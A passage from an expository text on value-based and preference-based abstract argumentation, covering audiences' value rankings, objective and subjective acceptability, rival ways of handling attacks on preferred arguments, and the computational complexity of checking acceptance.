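The restriction to one attacker per argument matters because an audience that accepts an argument despite one attack may reject it because of another, so we have to consider all the attacks together. The charge on drivers, for example, has two attackers. If we considered only one objection and its reply at a time, we would find in each case that one audience accepts the charge. When we consider both objections together, neither audience accepts it.

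### Why arguments have to share values

An attacked argument can be objectively acceptable only if there are fewer values than arguments. Suppose instead that every argument has a different value, and that Y attacks X. An audience that ranks Y's value highest must accept Y, because every attack on Y fails. Y then defeats X, so X is not objectively acceptable. Kim and colleagues point out that in such a framework at least one audience accepts each argument, but only unattacked arguments are accepted by every audience. The method is then useful for little more than identifying the unattacked arguments.

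The same reasoning gives the more specific condition that every attacker of an objectively acceptable argument must itself face an attack from an argument with the same value as the attacker. Audiences that rank that value highest must still reject the attacker, and for them only an argument with the same value can defeat it. In the red and blue cycle, A meets this condition because blue B attacks A's attacker, blue C. The charge on drivers fails it because both replies appeal to the other value. The condition is not sufficient, because the first blue argument in the cycle of seven meets it without being objectively acceptable.

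Objective acceptability therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the values. If blue in the red and blue cycle were split into two values, one for B and one for C, none of the three arguments would be objectively acceptable. Similarly, an analyst who groups equality of income and equality of opportunity under "equality" may find a consensus that would disappear if the two were treated as separate values. The consensus is genuine only if nobody in the audience would rank one above the other in a way that affects the verdict.

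### Six rankings of a city's priorities

The city-development dispute has three values, so the argument for each verdict can run through several values at once. The previous section worked out the verdicts for two of the six possible rankings, and the same procedure gives the full set (s stands for sustainability, e for economics and t for traffic):

| Ranking, highest value first | Accepted arguments |
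|---|---|
| Sustainability, economics, traffic | s2, e1, t1, t2 |
| Economics, sustainability, traffic | s2, e1, t1, t2 |
| Economics, traffic, sustainability | s2, e1, t1, t2 |
| Sustainability, traffic, economics | s2, e2, t1, t2 |
| Traffic, sustainability, economics | s2, e2, t1, t2 |
| Traffic, economics, sustainability | s1, e2, t1, t2 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that every argument is subjectively acceptable in the wider sense, and that only t1 and t2 are objectively acceptable. Nothing attacks t2, so its status is obvious. The status of t1 is less obvious, because s1 attacks it and even a credulous reasoner rejects t1 in the plain framework.

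The argument s1 can defeat t1 only if it survives the attack of s2, which no ranking can remove. Only e2 can defend s1, and it defeats s2 if economics ranks above sustainability. But e2 survives the attack of e1 only if t2 defeats e1, which requires traffic to rank above economics. Any audience that accepts s1 must therefore rank traffic above economics and economics above sustainability. Five of the six audiences reject s1 and so accept t1. The sixth accepts both arguments, because it ranks traffic above sustainability and the attack of s1 on t1 therefore fails.

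The label "subjectively acceptable" doesn't distinguish s2, which five of the six rankings in the table support, from s1, which only one supports. Even these counts don't measure public support, since most people in the city might hold the one ranking that doesn't support s2. Knowing which preferences matter is more useful. Anyone who ranks sustainability above economics accepts s2, and so does anyone who ranks economics above traffic, so a planner who wants agreement on s2 need not persuade people to adopt a complete ranking.

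### Which audiences count

"Every audience" may mean every possible ranking of the values. Three values can be ranked in six ways, and ten in more than three million, most of which probably have no adherents. An argument that passes this test will be accepted however the values are reordered, but another argument can fail because of a single ranking that nobody holds. Counting only the participants' rankings avoids this problem, but then the result may change when someone joins the discussion, leaves it, or changes their mind.

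Bench-Capon's rule that fact ranks first excludes some rankings on principle. In the 2003 paper he calls the remaining ones "reasonable", and still calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is acceptable under all of them. Bench-Capon and colleagues instead represent a group by the preferences its members share, whatever these are, and consider every complete ranking compatible with them. If the group shares no preferences, all rankings qualify, and they call this the "universal audience". The name recalls Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca, but their universal audience was an ideal of reasonable people, while this one includes every possible ordering of the values, however strange.

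When audiences are removed, the sets of objectively acceptable and indefensible arguments can only grow or stay the same. If every audience in a group accepts an argument, so does every audience in any smaller group drawn from it, and the same holds if none of them accepts it. The set of arguments in dispute can therefore only shrink or stay the same. If everyone in the city ranks economics above traffic, only the first three rankings in the table remain, and all three give the same verdicts. Then s2 and e1 become objectively acceptable, s1 and e2 become indefensible, and no argument is left in dispute, even though people still disagree about where sustainability belongs.

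Two groups can also hold opposite preferences without disagreeing about a particular argument. Bench-Capon and colleagues say that two groups have "grounds for agreement" over an argument if each group's preferences are compatible with some ranking that accepts it, or if neither group's preferences are compatible with any such ranking. In the city example, one group may rank sustainability above economics and another may do the opposite, while neither has decided where to rank traffic. They still have grounds for agreement over s2, because each can accept it under at least one complete ranking. They have none over s1, which only the second group could ever accept. This standard is generous, since the groups also have grounds for agreement over e1 and over e2, even though no complete ranking accepts both. Meeting it shows that agreement is possible, but the groups would still have to decide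 where to rank traffic.

When the participants are known, we can measure how closely they agree. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) defines an agent's satisfaction with a joint position as the share of arguments on which the position matches the agent's own verdicts, counting both acceptances and rejections. In the paper's example, a and b attack each other, c attacks b, and d attacks c. Each argument has a different value. One agent prefers a's value to b's and accepts {a, d}. Another has the opposite preference and accepts {b, d}. The third prefers only c's value to d's and accepts {a, c, d}. The position {a, d} gives the three agents satisfaction of 1, 1/2 and 3/4 respectively. No position gives the least satisfied agent more than 1/2, and Kampik and Nieves call this figure the degree of minimal agreement. The highest possible average satisfaction is 3/4.

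These figures are more informative than the fact that d is the only argument all three accept, but they count every argument equally. If a and b are rival proposals and the other two arguments are side issues, the agent who prefers b is half satisfied with {a, d} despite losing on the only question that matters. Kampik and Nieves let the group choose which arguments to count. If the group counts only a and b, that agent's satisfaction falls to zero.

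The choice of audiences can greatly affect the result. If only one complete ranking of values is included, every argument is either objectively acceptable or indefensible. An analyst should therefore report which rankings were included and why, because the claim that every audience accepts an argument means little without that information.

A person can also influence the result by deciding which considerations carry weight. *Choosing the Lens* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that proposes a change to a computer service. The team can influence whether performance, reliability or finance reviewers examine the change, but not how those reviewers rank their concerns. In the paper's model, when a perspective is switched off, its arguments stay in the debate but can no longer attack other arguments.

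In one abstract example, two arguments, a and b, attack both the team's proposal and each other. Argument a shares the proposal's perspective, so its attack on the proposal succeeds under every ranking. Only b can defend the proposal against a, but whenever b is strong enough to defeat a, it also defeats the proposal. The proposal is therefore indefensible while all perspectives are active. If the team switches off the perspective that the proposal shares with a, the attack from a fails, which no change of ranking could achieve. A fourth argument, from a perspective that ranks above b's, then defeats b, and the proposal is accepted.

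### When someone adds an argument

An argument can lose its objective acceptability as soon as someone makes a new argument. Christie's reply did this to Coleman's claim that compensation would respect Carla's rights. In the red and blue chain without the cycle, where A attacks B and B attacks C, every audience accepts A. Suppose that someone attacks A with a new argument, D. The effect depends on D's value:

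| Version of the chain | Accepted if red ranks higher | Accepted if blue ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, B |
| With D red | B, D | B, D |
| With D blue | A, C, D | B, D |

If D is red, it defeats A for every audience. A and C become indefensible and B becomes objectively acceptable, so all audiences now agree about all three arguments. If D is blue, it defeats A only for audiences that prefer blue. A becomes subjectively acceptable, but the verdicts on B and C do not change, because these audiences already ignored A's attack on B.

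In the 2002 paper, Bench-Capon turns such effects into advice for debaters in disputes with two values. To make an objectively acceptable argument indefensible, a debater should attack it with an argument that has the same value, or attack an odd-numbered argument earlier in its chain in the same way. Attacking the first argument of the chain with an argument that has the other value can divide the audiences but cannot win over both. The model shows where a new objection would be effective, but a debater may not find a good one with the right value.

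Kampik and Nieves use a principle they call weak cautious monotony, under which, if no new argument attacks a given extension, all the arguments in that extension also belong to some extension of the enlarged framework. For an audience with a complete ranking and no cycles within a single value, this means that the arguments it already accepts stay accepted if no new argument attacks them. A judge can therefore check whether a late argument attacks anything in the accepted set before working through the whole debate again, but only once that argument has been made.

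### From arguments to what follows from them

Jeromela extends the distinction between objective and subjective from single arguments to logical consequences. In the thesis, each argument has a value and a claim, which is written as a logical formula. A claim F is a subjective consequence of a set of premises if, under at least one ranking, every argument that defeats F also defeats at least one of the premises. If this holds under every ranking, F is an objective consequence. Informally, a claim follows from premises when nobody can successfully object to it without also successfully objecting to a premise.

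Suppose the premise is an argument from equality for raising taxes and spending the money on schools, and the conclusion is an argument from enterprise for raising taxes. An objection from enterprise attacks both. For an audience that puts enterprise first, the objection defeats both arguments, so the conclusion follows from the premise. For an audience that puts equality first, the objection defeats only the conclusion, so the conclusion does not follow. In ordinary logic, however, anyone who accepts that the government should raise taxes and fund schools must accept that it should raise taxes. The results differ because Jeromela's definition compares whole arguments, including their values, and the audience that puts equality first accepts the argument for higher taxes from equality but not the one from enterprise.

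## Ignoring, reversing or keeping attacks on preferred arguments

Every verdict so far relies on Bench-Capon's rule that an attack has no effect if the audience prefers the value of the argument under attack. Other researchers agree that preferences should matter when one argument attacks another, but some would reverse the attack and others would keep it. The choice changes which arguments every audience accepts.

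### One ordering of the arguments

The idea that a strong argument can withstand an attack from a weaker one predates value-based argumentation. Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, trace it to work by Simari and Loui in the early 1990s, in which arguments from specific information overrode arguments from general information. Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol later built it into Dung's theory. Their preference-based framework has a set of arguments, a set of attacks and a single preference ordering directly on the arguments, which may leave some pairs uncompared. An attack is critical if its target ranks above its source. Amgoud and Cayrol delete the critical attacks and apply Dung's definitions to the framework that remains.

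The ordering can reflect anything that makes one argument stronger than another, such as the certainty of its premises or the expertise of the speaker. If it reflects an audience's ranking of values, deleting attacks on preferred arguments leaves exactly the defeats that Bench-Capon defines for that audience. For this reason, Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, treat the value-based framework as a special case of the preference-based one. Strictly, each audience gives one such case, and a value-based framework is a family of these cases with the same arguments and attacks. Atkinson and Bench-Capon start instead from the value-based framework, which they consider much like a preference-based one if every argument has its own value and there is only one audience.

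Ordering the arguments directly lets someone put a large gain in equality above a tiny gain in enterprise, and a large gain in enterprise above both, which no ranking of the two values can express. But someone has to compare the individual arguments, and earlier comparisons do not determine where a new argument belongs. A ranking of values covers a new argument as soon as we know which value it promotes.

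### When an argument and its attacker are both accepted

Suppose Y attacks X, X does not attack Y, and X ranks higher. Deletion removes the only attack, so the sole preferred extension is {X, Y}. Amgoud and Vesic object that an extension is supposed to represent a coherent point of view, but this one contains both X and the argument that attacks it.

Their 2014 paper illustrates the problem with a conversation about a violin. An expert says that the violin is expensive because Stradivari made it. A three-year-old says that Stradivari did not make it. The child's denial attacks the expert's argument, but the expert's argument ranks higher, so under deletion the attack is removed and both arguments are accepted.

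The mistake can also affect other arguments. Suppose a second child says the violin is solid because Stradivari made it, and the first child says it is uninteresting because it is not solid. The first child's denial that Stradivari made it also attacks the second child's argument, which in turn attacks the claim that the violin is uninteresting. If the only preference is for the expert over the first child, deletion accepts the expert's argument and both of the first child's, because the denial still defeats the second child's argument when it should have been rejected in favour of the expert's.

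The 2011 paper contains a purely logical example, with three premises that cannot all be true: *x*, not-*y*, and "if *x* then *y*". We can read *x* as "the shop is open" and *y* as "its lights are on". Six arguments are enough to represent the conflict:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* | *x* |
| 2 | not-*y* | not-*y* |
| 3 | if *x* then *y* | if *x* then *y* |
| 4 | *x*; not-*y* | *x* and not-*y* |
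| 5 | not-*y*; if *x* then *y* | not-*x* |
| 6 | *x*; if *x* then *y* | *y* |

One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises. Argument 5 therefore attacks 1, 4 and 6, which use *x*. Argument 4 attacks 3, 5 and 6, which use the conditional, and argument 6 attacks 2, 4 and 5, which use not-*y*. Without preferences there are three preferred extensions, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 6} and {2, 3, 5}, and each amounts to giving up one of the three premises.

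Now suppose that *x* is more certain than the other two premises, and that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. Argument 1 then ranks above the other five, which are equal. The only critical attack is the one from 5 on 1. If we delete it, {1, 2, 3, 5} becomes a preferred extension with both *x* and not-*x* among its conclusions, so learning which premise is most certain has made a consistent position contradictory.

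This can happen only when a critical attack is one-sided. The arguments for higher and lower taxes attack each other, so if the weaker argument's attack is deleted, the stronger argument's attack still prevents both from being accepted together. One might therefore require every attack to be mutual, and Amgoud and Vesic report that Kaci has argued for this. They reply that mutual attacks cause other problems in logic. If we make all the attacks in the shop example mutual, no two of arguments 1, 2 and 3 are in conflict, so {1, 2, 3} becomes a preferred extension. Its three premises are jointly inconsistent, although any two are compatible.

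Amgoud and Vesic propose reversing critical attacks. In the shop example, argument 1 then defeats argument 5, which leaves {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 6}. Both contain *x*, but they differ in which of the two less certain premises they leave out. Brewka's "preferred sub-theories", an independent approach to inconsistent information, give the same result. Each sub-theory contains as many of the most certain premises as consistency allows, then as many as possible from the next level, and so on. Amgoud and Vesic prove that, for arguments built and ranked as in the example, these sub-theories correspond one-to-one to the stable extensions (those that defeat every argument outside them) that reversal produces.

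The 2011 paper reaches the same result from general conditions on how to compare sets of arguments. Three of them are easy to state:

- A set without internal conflict beats any set with one.
- In a one-sided attack that is not critical, the attacker beats its target.
- In a critical attack, the target beats the attacker.

Amgoud and Vesic extend the last two conditions from single arguments to sets, and add that a comparison should depend only on the arguments the sets do not share. They prove that every comparison meeting the conditions selects the same best sets, and that these are the stable extensions of the framework with its critical attacks reversed. The result will persuade only people who accept the conditions. Anyone who wants to keep an overridden objection on record will reject the first, and anyone who thinks a good objection should succeed whatever its rank will reject the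 third.

### Four reductions

Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation* (2018), doubt the third condition. They imagine a parent who refuses to let a child watch television on a weekday evening because the child has lessons. The child answers that the lessons have been cancelled. If the parent's argument ranks higher, reversing the attack makes it defeat the child's, so the parent wins without answering the child's point. Kaci and colleagues think the parent should have to find another argument. Deleting the attack doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves both arguments accepted, even though the parent's refusal depends on lessons that the child says are cancelled.

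They therefore add two new rules to the existing ones. They call each rule a reduction, because it turns attacks and preferences into a plain set of defeats to which Dung's definitions apply. All four keep every attack that is not critical. If two arguments attack each other and one ranks higher, all four delete the weaker argument's attack. They differ only when Y attacks X, X ranks higher and X does not attack Y:

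| Reduction | Resulting defeats | Preferred extensions if X and Y are the only arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | None | {X, Y} |
| Reverse | X defeats Y | {X} |
| Keep | Y defeats X | {Y} |
| Keep and reverse | Each defeats the other | {X} and {Y} |

Keeping the attack gives the sensible answer about television, because the child's unanswered news defeats the refusal. But in the violin shop it lets the three-year-old defeat the expert, and in the logical example it restores all three original extensions, including the one that gives up the most certain premise. Kaci and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a less preferred argument should not win. Their combined rule, keeping and reversing, leaves both conversations undecided.

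### Selecting among whole positions

Another approach is to keep every attack, calculate the extensions of the plain framework, and then use the preference ordering to choose the best of them. Alfano, Greco and colleagues prefer this approach in *Preferences and Constraints in Abstract Argumentation* (2023) and illustrate it with a lunch menu. Fish and meat exclude each other, as do white and red wine, and meat rules out white wine. The three preferred extensions are fish with white, fish with red, and meat with red. A customer who prefers meat to fish should get meat with red.

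The result depends on how we turn a preference between arguments into a preference between sets. Amgoud and Vesic discuss a "democratic" comparison, in which one set is at least as good as another if each argument found only in the other is worse than some argument found only in the first. This comparison selects both fish with white and meat with red, because the customer has not compared white wine with anything. Kaci and colleagues rank a set lower if it contains the less preferred of two arguments and its rival contains the preferred one, provided that no other preference favours the first set. This comparison selects only meat with red. Alfano and colleagues adopt it because the stricter standards could require a huge number of stated preferences in a large framework.

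They set reductions aside on the ground that the resulting extensions may contain conflicts, but of the four reductions above, this is true only of deletion. Selection, however, can choose only between positions that the plain framework already allows. In the four-argument version of Hal's case, the plain framework has a single preferred extension, in which Hal was wrong to take the insulin. Selection would therefore give that verdict for every audience, including one that puts life above everything else.

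Amgoud and Vesic first reverse the critical attacks and then, if several extensions remain, select among them. The second step is unnecessary when the audience has a complete ranking of values and no cycle of attacks lies within a single value. After reversal, every defeat runs from an argument to one whose value ranks no higher, so a cycle of defeats could exist only within a single value. Bench-Capon's theorem that exactly one preferred extension exists under these conditions therefore holds for reversal as well as for deletion. Selection could still help an audience whose ranking is incomplete.

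### Red and blue under the rival reductions

The red and blue arguments from the previous section show how much depends on the reduction. A is red, and B and C are blue. In the chain, A attacks B and B attacks C. In the cycle, C also attacks A. If red ranks higher, the only critical attack is that of C on A, which exists only in the cycle. If blue ranks higher, the only critical attack is that of A on B. All of these attacks are one-sided, so the four reductions come apart:

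| Reduction | Cycle, red higher | Cycle, blue higher | Chain, red higher | Chain, blue higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | A, C | A, B | A, C | A, B |
| Reverse | A | B | A, C | B |
| Keep | none | none | A, C | A, C |
| Keep and reverse | A | B | A, C | A, C or B |

In the cycle, A is objectively acceptable only under deletion. With reversal, the audience that prefers red accepts only A, because A defeats both B and C, and the audience that prefers blue accepts only B. Keeping and reversing gives the same two verdicts. If red ranks higher, for instance, A and C defeat each other, but C has no defence against B, so only A can be accepted. With keeping, the cycle stays intact and neither audience accepts any argument.

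In the chain, reversal makes B defeat A when blue ranks higher, even though nothing attacks A, so A is no longer objectively acceptable. An audience can thus reject an unanswered objection simply because it serves a less important value. If every argument has a different value, this happens to any argument that attacks another, since some audience ranks the target's value first. Under reversal, the only arguments that every audience would then accept are those that neither attack nor are attacked.

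If attacks on preferred arguments are kept, rankings make no difference in this chain because none of its attacks is mutual. Both audiences accept A and C, so C is objectively acceptable under this reduction, although one of the two audiences rejects it under deletion. A statement that every audience accepts an argument is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reduction as well as the rankings.

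In some cases the choice affects the record of a decision more than the decision itself. For Hal's case with Coleman's three arguments and Christie's reply, deletion gives {A, B, D} if life ranks higher and {A, C, D} if property does, while reversal gives {A, D} and {A, C}. These smaller sets are exactly the arguments on which Bench-Capon and colleagues would have each audience act, so the verdicts on taking the insulin and paying for it do not change. For the audience that puts life first, reversal removes the acknowledgement that Hal infringed Carla's property rights. With keeping, both audiences accept {B, D}, and Hal has no justification under either ranking.

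### Which properties should a reduction have?

Kaci and colleagues compare the four reductions and selection on six principles, for several of Dung's definitions of an extension. Their conclusion is based mostly on two of these principles. Conflict-freeness requires that no extension contain both an argument and its attacker. Extension growth requires that stating more preferences never remove an argument from the set that all extensions share. Growth would be convenient when a system asks a user for one preference after another, because the list of accepted arguments would only get longer.

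Deletion is the only one of the five methods that violates conflict-freeness. Reversal violates growth, as does keeping and reversing. In the two-argument example, Y is accepted before anyone states a preference, but afterwards reversal accepts only X, and keeping and reversing leaves nothing that both extensions share. Kaci and colleagues conclude that someone who wants both properties should choose either keeping or selection, and should use grounded extensions or complete ones. (A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.)

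Their table also lists growth as holding under deletion for these two kinds of extension, but the red and blue chain is a counterexample. An audience without preferences accepts A and C. If it adds a preference for blue, it accepts A and B under deletion, and so loses C. The justification given in the table is that deletion only removes attacks, but removing an attack on one argument can let that argument defeat another.

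None of the methods guarantees growth for preferred extensions, the kind this account has used throughout. Suppose that X and Z attack each other, X attacks Y, and Y attacks Z. Without preferences, the only preferred extension is {X}. If the audience then prefers Z to X, all four reductions delete X's attack on Z. This leaves a cycle of three arguments, so the audience accepts none of them.

Growth is probably not worth having here. An audience without preferences starts from the plain framework, and every ranking adds preferences to it. If growth held for grounded extensions, every audience would have to accept everything in the plain grounded extension, but value-based argumentation exists partly so that a ranking can lead an audience to reject such an argument. Growth is not obviously right for facts either. Someone who hears only the child's denial and the expert's claim, and then learns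 which speaker is the expert, should be ready to withdraw an argument.

Selection meets the requirement in a rather trivial way. There is only one grounded extension, so there is nothing to select. The grounded extension is also the smallest complete extension. Every other complete extension contains all its arguments, so none can be ranked above it. The arguments that all the best extensions share are therefore the same whatever the preferences.

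Later work has extended the comparison. A handbook chapter, also entitled *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compares the four reductions on ten principles. *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation under a Claim-Centric View* considers which claims to accept when several arguments can support the same claim. It reports further differences between the reductions and recommends choosing among them carefully.

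### Keeping the cost of a decision on record

Defenders of deletion deny that conflict-freeness is always desirable. Bench-Capon and Atkinson say that it suits questions of truth, but that two practical arguments can conflict and both be acceptable, as with taking the train or the plane to Paris. The example does not quite support the point, because in their model the two arguments attack each other. For an audience that prefers comfort, the argument for the train defeats the argument for the plane under all four reductions, so the argument for the plane is not accepted.

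A better example comes from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's discussion of speed cameras. Reduced to three arguments, it runs as follows:

- Install cameras, because they will save lives.
- Install cameras, because they will make drivers obey the speed limit.
- Cameras intrude on people's privacy.

The argument about privacy attacks both of the others, and neither attacks it. Suppose that an audience ranks life first, freedom second and compliance with the law third. If the attack on the argument about lives is deleted, the audience accepts that argument and the one about privacy, which defeats the one about compliance. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would describe the privacy argument as "ineffective" against cameras that save lives, because the audience does not act on it even though nobody has refuted it. The audience therefore holds that intrusion is justified to save lives, but not merely to make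 drivers obey the law.

With reversal, the argument about lives defeats the argument about privacy, which can then no longer defeat the argument about compliance. The audience therefore accepts compliance as a reason for cameras, although it ranks freedom above compliance. The long version of the violin conversation has the same structure, in which an overridden argument also attacks another argument. Letting that attack succeed seemed absurd in the violin case, because the child was probably wrong about the maker, but it seems correct here, because cameras intrude on privacy just as much when they save lives.

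Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that reversal does not separate defeated arguments from those "which must be acknowledged even though not followed". They also use the acknowledged objections to choose between options. Suppose the government could save lives either with cameras or by educating drivers, and can afford both. They would lean towards education, because the privacy objection does not attack that proposal. But their model also contains the objection that education costs money. An audience that ranks life above the budget overrides this objection too, so one acknowledged objection remains against each option. The choice then depends on whether the audience cares more about privacy or money.

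The objection can remain beside the decision only if it states a cost. If it instead takes the form "do not install the cameras", it cannot guide action together with "install the cameras". It is then natural to record a mutual attack, which deletion resolves without leaving a conflict. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's full model, the objection is worded as a reason not to install cameras, so an accepted set may look like a contradictory instruction until the reader separates the costs from the recommendations.

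### Looking inside the arguments

Another reply is that the problem comes from ignoring the structure of arguments. Kaci and colleagues attribute this view to Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken, who work with arguments built from premises and rules. In their theory, an attack targets a particular part of an argument, and the relevant preference is between the attacker and that part.

This changes the result in the shop example. Argument 5 concludes not-*x*, so its attacks on arguments 1, 4 and 6 all target the premise *x*. That premise is more certain than argument 5, so all three attacks fail, whereas comparing whole arguments removed only the attack on argument 1. Arguments 4 and 6 still defeat argument 5, which no longer defeats them. The preferred extensions are {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 6}, the same as with reversal, although we have only deleted attacks.

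The same treatment works for the violin conversation. The expert's argument contains a smaller one, that Stradivari made the violin. This and the child's denial contradict each other, so once the smaller argument is in the network, each attacks the other. Deletion removes the child's attacks and leaves the expert's, so the denial loses. On this view, the original network was missing an attack, and reversal is a way of guessing that attack from the preference.

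Amgoud and Vesic answer that Modgil and Prakken need many complicated conditions to secure basic properties, while reversal works for any record of attacks. They also point out that in Modgil and Prakken's theory, attacks on the step from premises to conclusion succeed regardless of preference. One such attack is the reply that a wall looks red only because a red lamp is shining on it. Amgoud and Vesic count this exemption as a gap, but it is hard to see why a preference for the person who reported a red wall should refute the point about the lamp. This case and the television example suggest that a rule applied without regard to what an attack means will sometimes reverse an attack that should have succeeded.

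### Keeping a second-best verdict

Gebhardt and Doder (2024), in *Determining Preferences over Extensions*, accept that the preferred argument should normally win but think that reversing attacks discards the alternative too readily. They replace the three-year-old in the violin shop with a second expert who is only slightly less well regarded than the first. The network and the ordering stay the same, because an ordering does not record how much stronger one argument is, but it now seems reasonable to keep considering the second expert's opinion.

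Their method considers every way of reversing some critical attacks and leaving the others as they were. With *k* critical attacks, there are 2ᵏ networks to examine. Reversing an additional critical attack always improves a network's rank, so the fully reversed network comes first and the original last. They offer two ways to rank those in between. One counts the reversals, and the other ranks one network above another only if it contains all the other's reversals and more. When the networks are ranked by count, an extension that occurs more often in the best group of networks beats its rivals, and the next group breaks any tie.

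In the violin shop, {expert} comes first and {denial} second. In the red and blue chain with blue ranked higher, {B} comes first and {A, C} second. In Hal's case, the best position is {A, D} for the audience that puts life first and {A, C} for the audience that puts property first, so their best positions disagree about compensation. Both audiences have {B, D} as their second-best position, in which Hal was wrong to take the insulin.

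This method seems most useful when the ordering is uncertain, as with two experts of similar standing. It fits rankings of values less well. If two arguments from property attack two arguments from life, an audience that puts life first has two critical attacks, and the method includes networks that reverse one attack and keep the other. In such a network, life is more important than property in one place and less important in another, so the network corresponds to no ranking. A judge unsure how to rank the two values would do better to compare the results of both rankings.

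### Facts, costs and vetoes

Amgoud and Vesic's examples rank factual claims by certainty or expertise, which value-based frameworks do not do. In those frameworks, all factual arguments share the top-ranked value, so an attack by a factual argument is never critical, and the four reductions all treat it the same way. This gives the right result in the television example whatever the parent's values are, because the news that the lessons are off is factual.

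The violin shop is a harder case. The expert and the child both make factual claims, so the child's denial defeats the expert's argument until someone replies to it. The obvious reply is that a three-year-old cannot identify the maker of a violin. Adding this reply takes more work than stating a preference for the expert, but it gives the others a reason they can examine and dispute. If the modeller prefers to order factual claims by reliability and has only the abstract network, reversal is the safest of the four reductions, provided the ordering concerns reliability on the point in dispute. The parent's authority over the child, for example, is not evidence about the school timetable.

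Keeping these attacks would cause a new problem with facts. An argument from life might claim that Carla's insulin must be plentiful because Hal would otherwise die. If it attacked a factual claim that did not attack it back, the attack would succeed even though facts rank first. Wishful thinking could then be ruled out only by never recording such attacks.

When arguments concern what to do, the appropriate reduction depends on what role an objection should have after the audience overrides it. Two proposals that exclude each other should attack each other, and then the reductions agree. If the objection names a drawback, deletion preserves it, so it can still count against other proposals. Reversal would suit a consideration that disappears when something more important overrides it. In Hal's case, deletion expresses the view that saving a life outweighs Carla's right to her insulin, although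 Hal has still infringed that right. Reversal expresses the view that the right does not apply in an emergency, so he had nothing to infringe.

Keeping attacks on preferred arguments is useful when an argument should act as a veto. A hospital may decide that a competent patient's refusal blocks a treatment, however highly the doctors rank health. If attacks on preferred arguments are deleted, the hospital can guarantee this only by admitting just those audiences that rank autonomy above health. But that gives every argument from autonomy the same power, including a complaint about the colour of the hospital gown. Keeping the attack only for refusals would avoid this, but it would mean applying different reductions to different attacks in one framework. Modgil and Prakken already do something similar when they let attacks on a step of reasoning succeed regardless of preference.

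## Computing acceptance across rankings and recovering rankings from verdicts

The networks so far have been small enough to evaluate by hand. Larger debates require a computer, and the amount of computation depends on what the judge wants to know. Except where they compare reductions, the results below assume Bench-Capon's rule, which deletes attacks on preferred arguments.

### One ranking and every ranking

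Acceptance is easy to compute for a judge with a known, complete ranking of values. Bench-Capon and colleagues note that if every cycle of attacks involves at least two values, the number of steps is proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks. The calculation is easy because a complete ranking breaks every such cycle. In a plain framework, there may be cycles left to resolve, so even deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension can be very hard.

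We could repeat this calculation for each ranking to learn whether at least one audience accepts an argument, or whether every audience does. But *k* values have *k*! rankings, so checking them all soon becomes impractical as *k* grows. The times in the table assume a thousandth of a second per ranking.

| Values | Rankings | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.002 seconds |
| 5 | 120 | 0.12 seconds |
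| 10 | 3,628,800 | about an hour |
| 15 | about 1.3 trillion | about 41 years |

There is probably no general shortcut. Dunne and Bench-Capon's *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (2004) showed that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable in the wider sense is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete. A problem is in NP if we can check a "yes" answer quickly when given suitable evidence, which here is a ranking under which the argument is accepted. It is in coNP if we can check a "no" answer quickly in the same way, here with a ranking under which the argument is rejected. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class, so a fast method for it would solve all the others too, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

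Bench-Capon and colleagues' proof turns a logic puzzle into a debate. Suppose we have to make each of *x*, *y* and *z* true or false so that three clauses hold: "*x* or *y* or *z*", "not-*x* or *y* or not-*z*", and "*x* or not-*y* or *z*". For *x* we create four arguments, p, q, r and s, where each attacks the next and s attacks p. We give p and r the value "*x* true", and q and s the value "*x* false". An audience that ranks "*x* true" higher accepts p and r, and one that ranks "*x* false" higher accepts q and s. Ranking these two values therefore amounts to choosing whether *x* is true. We do the same for *y* and *z*.

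Each clause then becomes an argument that attacks one final argument. The p argument for *x* attacks every clause containing *x*, and the q argument attacks every clause containing not-*x*. The clauses and the final argument all share a seventh value, so any clause that survives defeats the final argument under every ranking. An audience therefore accepts the final argument only if every clause is defeated by an argument for one of its true parts. In this puzzle it is enough to rank "*x* true" above "*x* false", "*y* true" above "*y* false", and the shared value last. A puzzle with hundreds of variables can be turned into a debate in the same way, so a fast method for finding an audience that accepts the final argument would solve every such puzzle quickly. For objective acceptability, the proof adds another argument, which has the shared value and is attacked only by the final argument.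 Every audience accepts this extra argument exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

A mediator might instead ask which disagreement about values matters. Dunne and Bench-Capon call the order of two values critical for an argument if the argument is accepted under some ranking with that order but under none with the reverse order. In the city-development dispute, placing economics above sustainability is critical for s1. No pair is critical for s2, because however we order any two values, s2 is accepted under some ranking with that order. Testing whether an order is critical means answering an NP question about that order and a coNP question about the reverse. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that this test is as hard as any problem that combines an NP question with a coNP question in this way.

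### Certifying paths

The problems become hard once arguments share values. Paul Dunne showed that they are hard when three arguments may share a value, even if the attacks form a tree, which would make the problems easy in a plain framework. He conjectured that limiting each value to two arguments would make them easy, as would a fixed limit on the number of attacks between arguments with the same value. Kim and colleagues disproved both conjectures by showing that the problems remain hard when no value has more than two arguments and the whole framework contains only one attack between arguments with the same value.

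The proof uses a "certifying path", which one can read as the record of a game about whether some audience accepts an argument. The proponent starts by asserting the argument. The opponent may reply with the other argument of the same value, if it attacks something the proponent has asserted and the proponent's latest argument does not attack it. The proponent must then attack the reply with a new argument that does not attack any of their own earlier ones, and its value has to rank above the values already used. The proponent wins when the opponent has no reply.

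In the city-development dispute, the game for s1 runs as follows:

1. The proponent asserts s1. The opponent replies with s2, whose attack on s1 no ranking can remove.
2. The proponent asserts e2, the only argument that attacks s2, which places economics above sustainability. The opponent replies with e1, which attacks e2.
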